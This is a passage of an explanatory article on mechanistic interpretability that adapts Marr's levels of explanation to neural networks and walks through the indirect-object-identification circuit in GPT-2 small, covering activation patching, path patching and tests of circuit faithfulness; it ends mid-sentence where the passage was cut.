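# Levels of explanation for neural network behaviour: behaviour, variables, algorithm and implementation

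## Marr's three levels and the four levels used to describe a circuit

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work it out from the network itself. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, defines it as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

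The four levels of explanation describe which outputs a network gives for which inputs, which quantities it computes along the way, which steps lead from one quantity to the next, and which parts of the network carry out those steps. They derive from a three-level scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr developed in the 1970s, partly with Tomaso Poggio, for the study of vision.

### Transformers, circuits and activation patching

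Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so every position in the text has a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the probability of each next token.

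Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. The vectors at successive positions are x₁, x₂ and so on. At position i, a head computes a query from xᵢ and a key from each of x₁, …, xᵢ. The better the key at position j matches the query, the larger the attention weight aⱼ; the attention weights sum to one. The head then adds W(a₁x₁ + … + aᵢxᵢ) to the residual stream at position i, where W is a matrix of trained weights. The attention weights determine which positions the information comes from, and W which part of it the head passes on. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

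Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are components, the parts of a network that a researcher can pick out as units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the graph of the model's whole computation. The nodes are components such as attention and MLP blocks, or features (the properties of the input that a network has learned to represent), and the edges represent the flow of information between them. *Unboxing the Black Box* also requires the subgraph to be minimal, meaning the smallest one responsible for the task. This is a stronger claim, since a researcher can show that a set of heads contributes to a behaviour without showing that a smaller set would fail.

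Researchers test such claims by intervening on the network. In activation patching, they run the model on a source input and save a component's activation. They then run the model on a target input, replace the component's activation with the saved one, and measure how the output changes. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, illustrate the method with the source text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a language model should continue with "ley", and a target text ending in "the argument must be val", which it should continue with "id". If a circuit is responsible for the first prediction, patching its output from the source into the target should change the prediction from "id" to "ley".

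A cruder test is to knock the component out. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero, but this can disrupt more than intended because later components may rely on its usual value as a constant offset. Many studies therefore replace the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. Both tests show that a component matters for a behaviour, but they do not rule out that other components matter as much. Davies and Khakzar cite cases in which knocking out a random circuit had a similar effect to knocking out the one researchers had identified.

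### Marr's three levels

Marr wanted a general account of what it takes to understand a device that processes information, whether a brain or a machine. The standard illustration is the supermarket cash register, from his book *Vision* (Marr, 1982).

The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because people expect a bill to follow certain rules: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the total, paying for them in two piles costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr takes these rules to define addition, so addition, rather than multiplication, is the right operation for the job. This explanation holds however the machine writes its numbers and whatever it is made of.

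The algorithmic level covers how the device adds numbers. The designer has to choose a representation for the numbers and a procedure for adding them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. In Arabic numerals, for example, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, but not whether it is a power of two. The choice of procedure depends on the representation. The usual procedure for Arabic numerals, which doesn't work for Roman numerals, is to add the digits in each column from right to left, carrying to the next column when the sum exceeds nine.

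The implementational level describes which physical parts carry out the procedure. These could be gears or transistors, and a child who adds two numbers on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the machine. Marr's more extreme example is a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by a standard algorithm.

Marr describes the three levels as only loosely coupled and argues that a researcher has to match the explanation to the phenomenon. The physical mechanisms of the eye explain the afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb. An account of the neurons alone would not explain the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, because it would leave out that the drawing has two plausible three-dimensional readings. Marr also gives an example of evidence that bears on only one level.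 Marr and Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, so they replaced the algorithm but kept their account of the problem the brain is solving.

In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), Marr and Poggio originally listed four "nearly independent" levels: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms to which the algorithm is committed, and the hardware. Marr merged the last two in *Vision*, leaving three.

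### From three levels to four

Marr's middle level contains two choices, a representation and a procedure. Machines with the same representation can use different procedures. For example, two machines can both store numbers in binary, but one adds them column by column and the other adds all columns at once. The procedure still depends on the representation, since a rule for carrying makes sense only in a notation with columns. Separating the two choices gives four levels for describing a network: its behaviour, the task variables it represents, the operations that compute one variable from others, and the components that carry out the operations. The task variables and operations together make up the algorithm.

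Davies and Khakzar come closest to stating this split. They divide mechanistic interpretability into "semantic interpretation", the study of what a network represents, and "algorithmic interpretation", the study of what operations it performs on these representations, and they place both at Marr's middle level. They do not count four levels themselves, but treating these as separate levels, alongside Marr's other two, gives four.

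An experiment on arithmetic shows why a network's variables and its operations are worth separating. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes how Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading one symbol at a time. A network could work out the contents of each bracket once it closes, or it could keep a running total and flip signs as needed. Both procedures end at −1, so the final answer cannot distinguish them. After the network has read the 3, however, the first procedure requires the value −1 and the second requires 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained small additional networks to recover these intermediate values from the activations, and the results fitted the running total better. They used this evidence about a task variable to choose between two sets of operations. The inference is indirect, because the network may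 not use a value that an observer can recover from its activations.

The induction head illustrates all four levels. It belongs to one of the first circuits that researchers identified in a transformer language model, and it copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the token "Durs" appears twice, and the token "ley" follows it the first time. In an earlier layer, a head that attends to the previous token adds a record of that token to each position, so the vector at "ley" records that "Durs" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, the second "Durs". This query matches the key at "ley", which the head computes from that record. The head then copies the token at the matching position, which raises the score for "ley".

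| Level | Question | Cash register | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which outputs go with which inputs? | The total is the sum of the prices | When a token recurs, the token that followed it before becomes more probable |
| Task variables | Which quantities does the system keep track of? | The digits of each price and the carry | The current token, and the token before each earlier position |
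| Operations | How does it get from one quantity to the next? | Add each column from the right and carry | Find the position whose preceding token equals the current one, then copy the token there |
| Components | Which parts carry this out? | Gears or transistors | A previous-token head, an induction head in a later layer, and the connection between them |

Showing that a claim in one row is true does not show that the claims in the other rows are. For example, a model that has seen the name "Dursley" many times in training could complete it from memory, without copying. Repeated sequences of random tokens are a better test of copying because the model cannot complete them from memory. The term "induction head" belongs to two rows because it identifies a component by the operation it performs. A researcher who gives a head that name because of its attention pattern is also making a claim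 about its operation, which needs separate evidence.

The top row is also narrower than Marr's computational level, which includes why the device does what it does. Zednik illustrates the difference with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It classified the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. A description of the network's outputs on those photographs would not have revealed this.

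### Levels of explanation and levels of size

The word "level" can also refer to an ordering by size, or by part and whole, which is easy to confuse with Marr's levels. In this ordering, a neuron is part of an MLP block, a block is part of a layer, and a layer is part of the whole model. *Unboxing the Black Box* uses "levels of analysis" in this sense when it describes the study of circuits as broader in scope.

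Marr's levels are independent of the size of the thing being described. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) call ordering by level and ordering by size orthogonal in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. A researcher can describe a single attention head by its behaviour (which inputs it maps to which outputs), the variables it uses, the operation it performs and the weights responsible. The same four descriptions apply to the whole model. Moving from a layer to a neuron gives a finer description at the level of components, but to reach the level of operations, a researcher has to say what the neurons compute, which even a list of ten thousand neurons with their weights does not do.

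The two orderings are still linked. Vilas and colleagues point out that the choice of components belongs to the implementation level but restricts what a researcher can find at the other levels. Some studies have looked for human concepts in single neurons, but later work suggests that networks often encode these concepts as directions across many neurons. If so, a study that accepts only single neurons as components will miss task variables that the network represents in this way.

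### How Marr's levels came into the study of neural networks

Early applications of Marr's levels to machine learning mostly concerned training. Davies and Khakzar cite a 2020 paper by Hamrick and Mohamed on a system that learns from reward. In that paper, the computational level is the task of choosing actions that earn the most reward, the algorithmic level is the learning algorithm, and the implementation level is the software, including the network's architecture. This use of the levels is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what the network has learned. Davies and Khakzar argue that Marr's levels are trivial for a trained network until someone interprets its internals, because without interpretation one can only call the vectors the representations and the whole computation the algorithm.

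Zednik, a philosopher, had already applied the levels to trained systems in 2019, turning them into four questions. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how, and the implementational level covers where. Different people need different answers. With software that assesses loans, a bank clerk has to know what to enter and what comes out, a rejected applicant wants to know why, and an engineer repairing the system needs to know how it works. Zednik uses "where" to refer to physical hardware. So a unit that controls whether trees appear in a network's generated images helps answer "how", but it helps answer "where" only if the network runs on special chips whose parts correspond to its units.

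Most later authors draw this line elsewhere. An attention head is a piece of software, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the substrate on which language models run is already well understood. If the implementational level meant chips, there would be little left to discover. So Vilas and colleagues treat the network as a virtual substrate, with heads and MLP blocks in the place that neurons and brain regions have in neuroscience. The level of components follows this usage, which extends Marr's idea by analogy. One drawback is that researchers have to decide for themselves what counts as a part of a network, whereas the gears of a cash register are easy to identify.

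Vilas and colleagues also use four levels, but not the same four. Between the algorithm and the implementation they add a level of "primitives", basic building blocks that a network reuses. Their example is factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". The computational level specifies the task, which is to return the attribute that matches a given subject and relation. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of attributes associated with France, with capitals, and with both, then combines the scores and picks the highest. The primitive used to raise the scores could be a key-value memory, which retrieves information associated with a pattern in the input, and MLP blocks could implement it. The algorithmic level includes both representations and steps. The primitives level revives, in a new form, the third of the levels Marr and Poggio proposed in 1976. Vilas and colleagues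 concede that the boundary between algorithms and primitives is not sharp, because both are described in the same vocabulary and only evidence can show that a given step is a basic building block.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a group largely from neuroscience, keep three levels and ask researchers to state which one their main claim belongs to. They give sample claims about a model that writes grammatical sentences. The computational claim is that the model can write such sentences. The algorithmic claim is that the model finds the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb to match. The implementation claim is that certain neurons encode the subject's number. The algorithmic claim contains a task variable (the subject's number) and several operations, and under the four-level scheme a researcher would test the variable and the operations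 separately.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, sort methods by level. At the computational level, they start from the best-known fact about a language model, that its training rewards it for predicting the next token. They therefore expect a model to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even where that should not matter. Results from GPT-4, a model from 2023, fit this expectation. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, which is rarer in ordinary text. At the algorithmic level, they rely on behavioural experiments like those psychologists run on people, such as the analysis of systematic errors. They place activation patching and induction heads at the implementation level.

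This last placement differs from that of Davies and Khakzar, who discuss the same methods under algorithmic interpretation. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) takes the middle position that mechanistic interpretability is strongest at the implementation level but can in principle contribute to the algorithmic one. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A patching experiment directly shows that a component affects the output, which is a fact about implementation. Testing a hypothesis about what the component computes takes a more specific experiment, such as an interchange intervention, which changes one task variable in the network and in the proposed algorithm together.

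### Whether the levels are separate

Some philosophers who study mechanisms doubt that Marr's levels are distinct kinds of explanation. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver regard the two upper levels as sketches of a mechanism, which become full explanations once someone fills in the parts. John Bickle and Valerie Hardcastle play down the distinction between algorithm and implementation. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, read this as the view that an explanation needs only the details of the implementation.

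Bechtel and Shagrir reply that each level answers a different question. They defend the algorithmic level by pointing to how parts are organised. If X and Y inhibit each other, then over a wide range of conditions the pair acts as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has fallen much lower. This holds whether X and Y are genes or something else, so a list of the parts in one cell would not explain why the pair behaves this way. For the computational level, they use the example of a group of neurons that integrates signals about the eye's velocity to produce signals about its position. Integration is the right function because position is the integral of velocity, a fact about eyes and motion that one would not learn by inspecting the neurons.

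The reply is stronger for artificial networks in one respect, because a complete record of every multiplication that a network performs on an input is always available. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that such a record amounts to a proof that the network gives its output on that input, but the record is neither concise nor illuminating. If an explanation required only implementation details, any network with public weights would already be fully explained.

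The levels are not fully independent. Marr asked in *Vision* whether they were and answered "Not really", though he held that the computational theory depends little on the other two. Bechtel and Shagrir agree that findings at one level narrow the options at the next, since some algorithms will not run on the parts available. The boundary between algorithm and implementation is especially hard to draw in a trained network. An engineer who builds a cash register chooses the procedure before the gears, whereas training adjusts all the weights at once and leaves no separate design behind. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur this boundary and that some explanations may have to cross it. Researchers who study a circuit also have to choose which components to analyse before they can look for operations, and Davies and Khakzar warn that an analysis of attention heads alone will miss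 whatever the MLP blocks contribute.

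## One circuit described at all four levels

Indirect object identification is the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The right answer is "Mary", who receives the drink. On such sentences, GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always gives the recipient's name a higher probability than the other name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads and proposed a role for each.

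GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each and is tiny by current standards. The circuit is still a standard test case because researchers can compare a new method's results with an earlier account. Some have corrected that account or filled gaps in it.

### The behaviour

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They filled the slots with common first names, places and objects, each one token long, and removed the last word to make a prompt. Every template also has a version with the first two names swapped, so the repeated name can come first or second. They call the repeated name, [B], the subject and the other name, [A], the indirect object.

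Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A token's logit is the score the model gives it, and the exponential of the logit difference is the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts the logit difference averaged 3.56, a value at which "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", and it was positive for 99.3% of the prompts.

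The logit difference compares only the two names and leaves out every other token. The correct name had an average probability of only 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used similar prompts but took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary as the model's answer. By that standard, GPT-2 small was right 92% of the time. The logit difference is useful for finding a circuit because a head that raises both names' logits equally does not change it, so only the parts of the network that tell the names apart affect it.

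### The task variables

In the example, "John" is the repeated name and comes first in the opening clause, and "Mary" is the other name. A network could arrive at "Mary" by using the repeated name's identity (avoid "John") or its position (avoid the name that came first). Both methods give the same answer, so the answer alone does not show which variable the network uses.

Wang and colleagues used patching to separate information about the subject's position from information about its identity. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they named S-inhibition heads, bring information about the subject to the last position in the prompt. The researchers patched the outputs of these heads from altered prompts into a run on the original prompt. One altered prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the drink to", reverses the subject's position and keeps its identity. Another uses two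 unrelated names in the original order, which keeps the position and makes the identity uninformative. A third, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to", reverses both.

| Identity of the repeated name | Logit difference, position unchanged | Logit difference, position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

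The effects of position and identity are roughly additive. Let P be 1 if the position is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed, and let T be 1, 0 or −1 if the identity is unchanged, unrelated or reversed. The logit difference is then close to 2.31P + 0.99T, with an average error of 7% of the original value. Position has more than twice the effect of identity. When both are reversed, the logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it originally fell short.

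This experiment did not show how the heads represent position. Adding text at the start of the sentence made no difference, so Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reached a different answer using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Three features in layer 5 affected the logit difference, and all three responded to a repeated name according to whether it had first appeared before or after "and".

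They then tested this idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". When the replacements came from a prompt with other names and extra text both at the start and between the two occurrences, but the same order around "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When they came from a prompt that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained. The variable therefore mostly represents whether the repeated name came before "and", which is narrower than position in general. This could not have been found with the original prompts, because all 15 templates join the names with "and".

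Mueller and colleagues used interchange interventions to look for position and identity in separate heads. The best assignment of whole heads put identity in head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10, both counted from zero) and position in the other three S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.6). The logit difference predicted from these variables had a root-mean-square error of about 1.6 relative to the network's actual logit difference. Looking for directions inside the heads reduced the error only to about 1.5. The network separates the two variables to some extent, but a model with just these two leaves much of the variation between prompts unexplained.

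### The operations

Wang and colleagues start from a procedure that a person could follow: list the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit does something similar in three operations:

1. At the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the last position, use that record to reduce attention to "John".
3. Copy the name that still receives attention to the output.

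The main difference is in the middle step. The network changes where later heads attend instead of removing "John", and the vectors at both occurrences of the name stay as they were.

None of these operations requires the model to identify the giver and the recipient. A procedure that parsed the grammar would give the same answers on the 15 templates, but a second mention of Mary should not affect it. GPT-2 small, however, ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23% of prompts when "Mary had a good day" was inserted before the last sentence, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead.

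### Path patching and the components

Activation patching lets everything after the patched head respond, so it cannot distinguish a head that raises the score of "Mary" directly from one that does so through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these cases apart. It measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, without letting the effect pass through other heads in between.

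The method needs an original prompt and a reference prompt. Here the reference prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Laura gave the drink to", so no name occurs twice. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, holding every head at its saved output except the sender, which gets its output from the reference prompt. The MLP blocks recompute as usual. Record what would now arrive at the receiver.
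3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver what was recorded, and let everything after it recompute.

If the logit difference falls sharply, the direct path from sender to receiver carries information that the model needs for the task. The receiver can be the residual stream just before the model computes its scores, or it can be the query, key or value input of a later head. The values are the information that the head takes from each position.

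The researchers worked backwards from the output. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching three heads, the name movers, lowered the logit difference. Patching two others, the negative name movers, raised it, because these heads work against the correct answer. The researchers then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing the values and keys of those heads led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and tracing the keys of the induction heads led to the previous-token heads. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers found these backup name movers by repeating the first search with the three name movers knocked out.

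| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Receiver that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" → first "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" → first "John" | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" → "and" | Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
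| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | Final residual stream |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | Final residual stream, with the opposite effect |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" → one or more of the names | Final residual stream, after knocking out the name movers |

The total of 26 counts the heads that take part in producing the logit difference. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few heads carry the answer at the last position. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from a prompt in which a different name was repeated, and counted how often the model switched to that prompt's answer. Replacing the outputs of three heads made the model switch more than 90% of the time, which no single head or pair did. This does not make the other 23 heads superfluous,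 since the three can only pass on a result that earlier parts of the network have computed.

### One sentence through the circuit

The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 add information to the vector at "and" that identifies the token before it as "John".

The model can first detect the repetition at the second "John". In layers 0 and 3, duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". In layers 5 and 6, induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", which is "and", and copy information from it. Induction heads usually work this way, but the result serves a different purpose here, because the model has no reason to predict "and". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes features consistent with this step, which pick up "and"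 from the position after the first "John" and so indicate that "John" was the first of two joined names. *InversionView* (2024), which reconstructs the inputs that would produce a given activation, also found that the output of head 5.5 contains the position of the earlier occurrence but not the name.

The vector at the second "John" now holds the token's identity, which was there from the start, and information about where the name appeared earlier. In layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads attend from the last token, "to", back to this vector and copy both pieces of information to the last position.

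In layers 9 and 10, the name movers compute their queries from the vector at "to". Because of the S-inhibition heads' output, these queries match the key at "Mary" better than the key at either "John". On average, 0.59 of the name movers' attention goes to the indirect object. The name movers copy "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position, which raises the logit for "Mary".

The negative name movers then lower the logit of "Mary", but it is still well ahead of that of "John" after the last layer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more specific account, in which both heads lower the logit of a token that the model is already predicting and that appeared earlier in the text.

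### Direct evidence and inference

Path patching shows directly which heads affect which others, but the evidence for the operation that each head performs varies from class to class.

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Wang and colleagues took the vector for a name after the first MLP block, multiplied it by a name mover's weight matrix, and converted the result into token scores. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched all four S-inhibition heads at once and saw the name movers' attention shift from "Mary" towards the first "John". This is direct evidence that the S-inhibition heads suppress attention to "John", although Wang and colleagues could not explain why these heads attend to the second "John".

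The claim that duplicate-token heads detect repetition rests largely on where they attend. On sequences of random tokens, two of the three attend strongly to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Establishing the operation would also require showing that their weights match identical tokens and that they copy positions. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for these checks. The variable has better support than the operation. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from prompts with a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. With a different name in the same position, the effect was less than 8%.

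The circuit consists only of attention heads, so the component-level description doesn't explain what the MLP blocks do. Knocking out any single block after the first made little difference, but knocking out all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model evidently needs them for the task.

The original account is also incomplete at the level of task variables. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the 26 heads with the full model prompt by prompt. The circuit matched the model's answer on more than 99% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only about 15% of those it gets wrong. Adding more heads at selected positions reproduced 137 more errors in a new test. The researchers then changed what these added heads read from the object in the sentence, so that "bone", for example, became "snack". This restored the correct name in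 107 of the 137 cases. The object John hands over is irrelevant to the right answer and is not a variable in the original account, yet it sometimes determines which name the model prefers.

### Leaving out one level

Stating the behaviour makes clear that the 26 heads explain why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it expects a name at all. To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average over reference prompts that also call for a name at the end. This left in place whatever makes the model expect a name, so the experiments could not find it. The names of the head classes also hold only for these prompts. Kissane and colleagues found that in other text, head 10.2, a backup name mover, copies digits and helps to complete web addresses.

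Without the task variables, the account would still describe how heads at the second "John" send a signal that turns attention away from the repeated name, but it would give no reason to expect that replacing "and" with "alongside" weakens that signal.

Leaving out the operations is easier to overlook, because the behaviour, the variables and the list of heads can all be right while the steps are wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the circuit. It includes the main classes of heads, but has the S-inhibition heads suppressing the logit of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found that these heads work through the name movers' queries. Both accounts end with "Mary" ahead of "John", but they predict different results if a researcher holds the name movers' attention fixed. The S-inhibition heads would still lower the logit of "John"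 in GPT-5's account, but would lose most of their effect in Wang and colleagues' account.

Without the components, the description is only a procedure that would solve the task, and nothing connects it to GPT-2 small. Other models may do the task differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites evidence that the Pythia family uses another circuit. The procedure also has no step that lowers the correct name's score, so someone working from it alone would have had no reason to look for the negative name movers.

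## Behaviour: stating what is to be explained

A behaviour consists of a function from inputs to outputs, a distribution of inputs, and a metric that scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour. In the indirect-object example, the function takes a sentence and returns the recipient's name, the distribution covers the sentences that the 15 templates generate, and the metric is the logit difference. Zhang and colleagues define a task in nearly the same way, as a distribution over prompts, a rule that gives the correct answer to each prompt, and a measure of success.

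Researchers usually fix all three before they look for components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) makes this the first step of its workflow, because a vaguely defined behaviour leads to a mix of circuits that is hard to interpret. *MechRL* (2026) describes the same first step. Every later claim depends on these choices, since a component that matters for one score on one set of prompts may not matter for a different score or set of prompts.

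### Changing the function, the inputs or the metric

The correct answer and the model's answer are different functions, although they agree on most prompts. A circuit that explains how GPT-2 small finds the recipient only has to find the recipient, but one that explains what the model does must also reproduce its mistakes. The original 26 heads fail to reproduce most of them, and Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in circuits from three automated searches. With the rest of the network held at average activations, these circuits matched the model on at least 97% of the prompts it gets right, but on no more than 42% of those it gets wrong. All three searches were designed to match the model's output, including its errors. When the researchers repeated one search and gave the errors half of the weight, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell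 from 98.7% to 91.0%.

A circuit that passed its original tests can fail on different inputs. The 15 templates name the recipient only once before the blank, and Wang and colleagues did not fully understand how the model handles a second mention. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using prompts that add one or two sentences about the recipient, such as "Mary was happy", before the sentence in which John gives the drink. They compared the logit difference of the full model with that of the original circuit running alone.

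| Times the prompt names the recipient | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The ratio measures faithfulness, and a perfect circuit would score 1. On the new prompts the circuit finds the recipient more reliably than the model does, which makes it a worse explanation of the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit is tested. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with averages. The duplicate-token heads keep their real input at the second "John" but not at the second "Mary", so "John" is the only repetition the circuit can detect. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two repeated names. When the researchers searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same heads as in the original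 circuit, but with extra connections from the added words.

A different metric can reveal failures even on ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) replaced the logit difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of every possible next token, and looked at the worst cases instead of the average. If the model gives token t the probability p(t) and the circuit gives it q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)). It is zero only when the two give every token the same probability. In the worst case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the model's first choice was "Tiffany" while the circuit's was "them". This result does not show whether the circuit still prefers "Tiffany" to "Sean", which is all that the original account set out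 to explain.

They noticed that many of the worst cases involved romantic objects and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to these. Six of the ten worst cases contain a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same prompt, so this list alone is weak evidence.

The result also depends on the reference inputs, which supply the activations that replace those in the rest of the network. The average divergence was 5.15 when the references could differ from the prompt in names, place and object, but 0.59 when they shared its place and object. Even then, the worst case was more than 15 standard deviations above the lower average, and some of the worst outputs repeated the giver's name, which is a failure by either metric. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats such measurement choices as part of the evidence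 for an interpretation. Researchers should therefore state the reference inputs along with the behaviour, because a circuit explains only the difference between a prompt and its reference.

### Why this function is the right one

Marr's computational level also requires a reason why the function suits the task. Shagrir and Bechtel illustrate this in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* with Marr and Poggio's work on how the brain combines the images from the two eyes. If each eye sees four dots, there are 16 ways to pair a dot in one image with a dot in the other, and only four are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system computes a pairing in which each dot matches at most one dot in the other image and the shift in position between matched dots changes smoothly almost everywhere.

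This function works because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and because the surfaces of most objects are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In a world of spiky objects, the same function would not find the correct pairs. Studying the neurons would show how the brain computes the pairing, but not why this pairing finds the dots that belong together.

A similar account of indirect objects would start from facts about text. Perhaps people seldom write about someone giving a thing to themselves, so that when a sentence names two people and one is the giver, the next word is usually the other person's name. That would explain why training on ordinary text favours a preference for the name that occurs once, and why this preference misleads the model when a passage mentions the recipient twice. To test this, a researcher would have to count such sentences in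 the training text, because experiments on attention heads cannot show how often they occur.

Circuit studies seldom provide such an account. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) calls the computational level "relatively underexplored" and says that most work maps functions onto structures. Vilas and colleagues similarly complain that many studies treat finding the components that affect a behaviour as a full mechanistic explanation. Both are judgements of the literature as of 2024 rather than counts. The workflow in *MechRL* is to choose a behaviour, choose the components, and then remove those the behaviour does not need, with no step for asking why the model should have the behaviour. Ku and colleagues came closer to what Marr wanted when they derived predictions about letter counting from the training objective, but those predictions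 do not concern a circuit.

### Circuits for variants of one task

If one mechanism handles a whole task, a circuit found on one version of the task should also explain its other versions. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of item while keeping the rule for the correct answer. For example, one variant of the indirect-object task replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

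For each variant they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. Their method estimates how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, averages the estimates, and keeps the top 5% of connections. They then scored the circuit's faithfulness as

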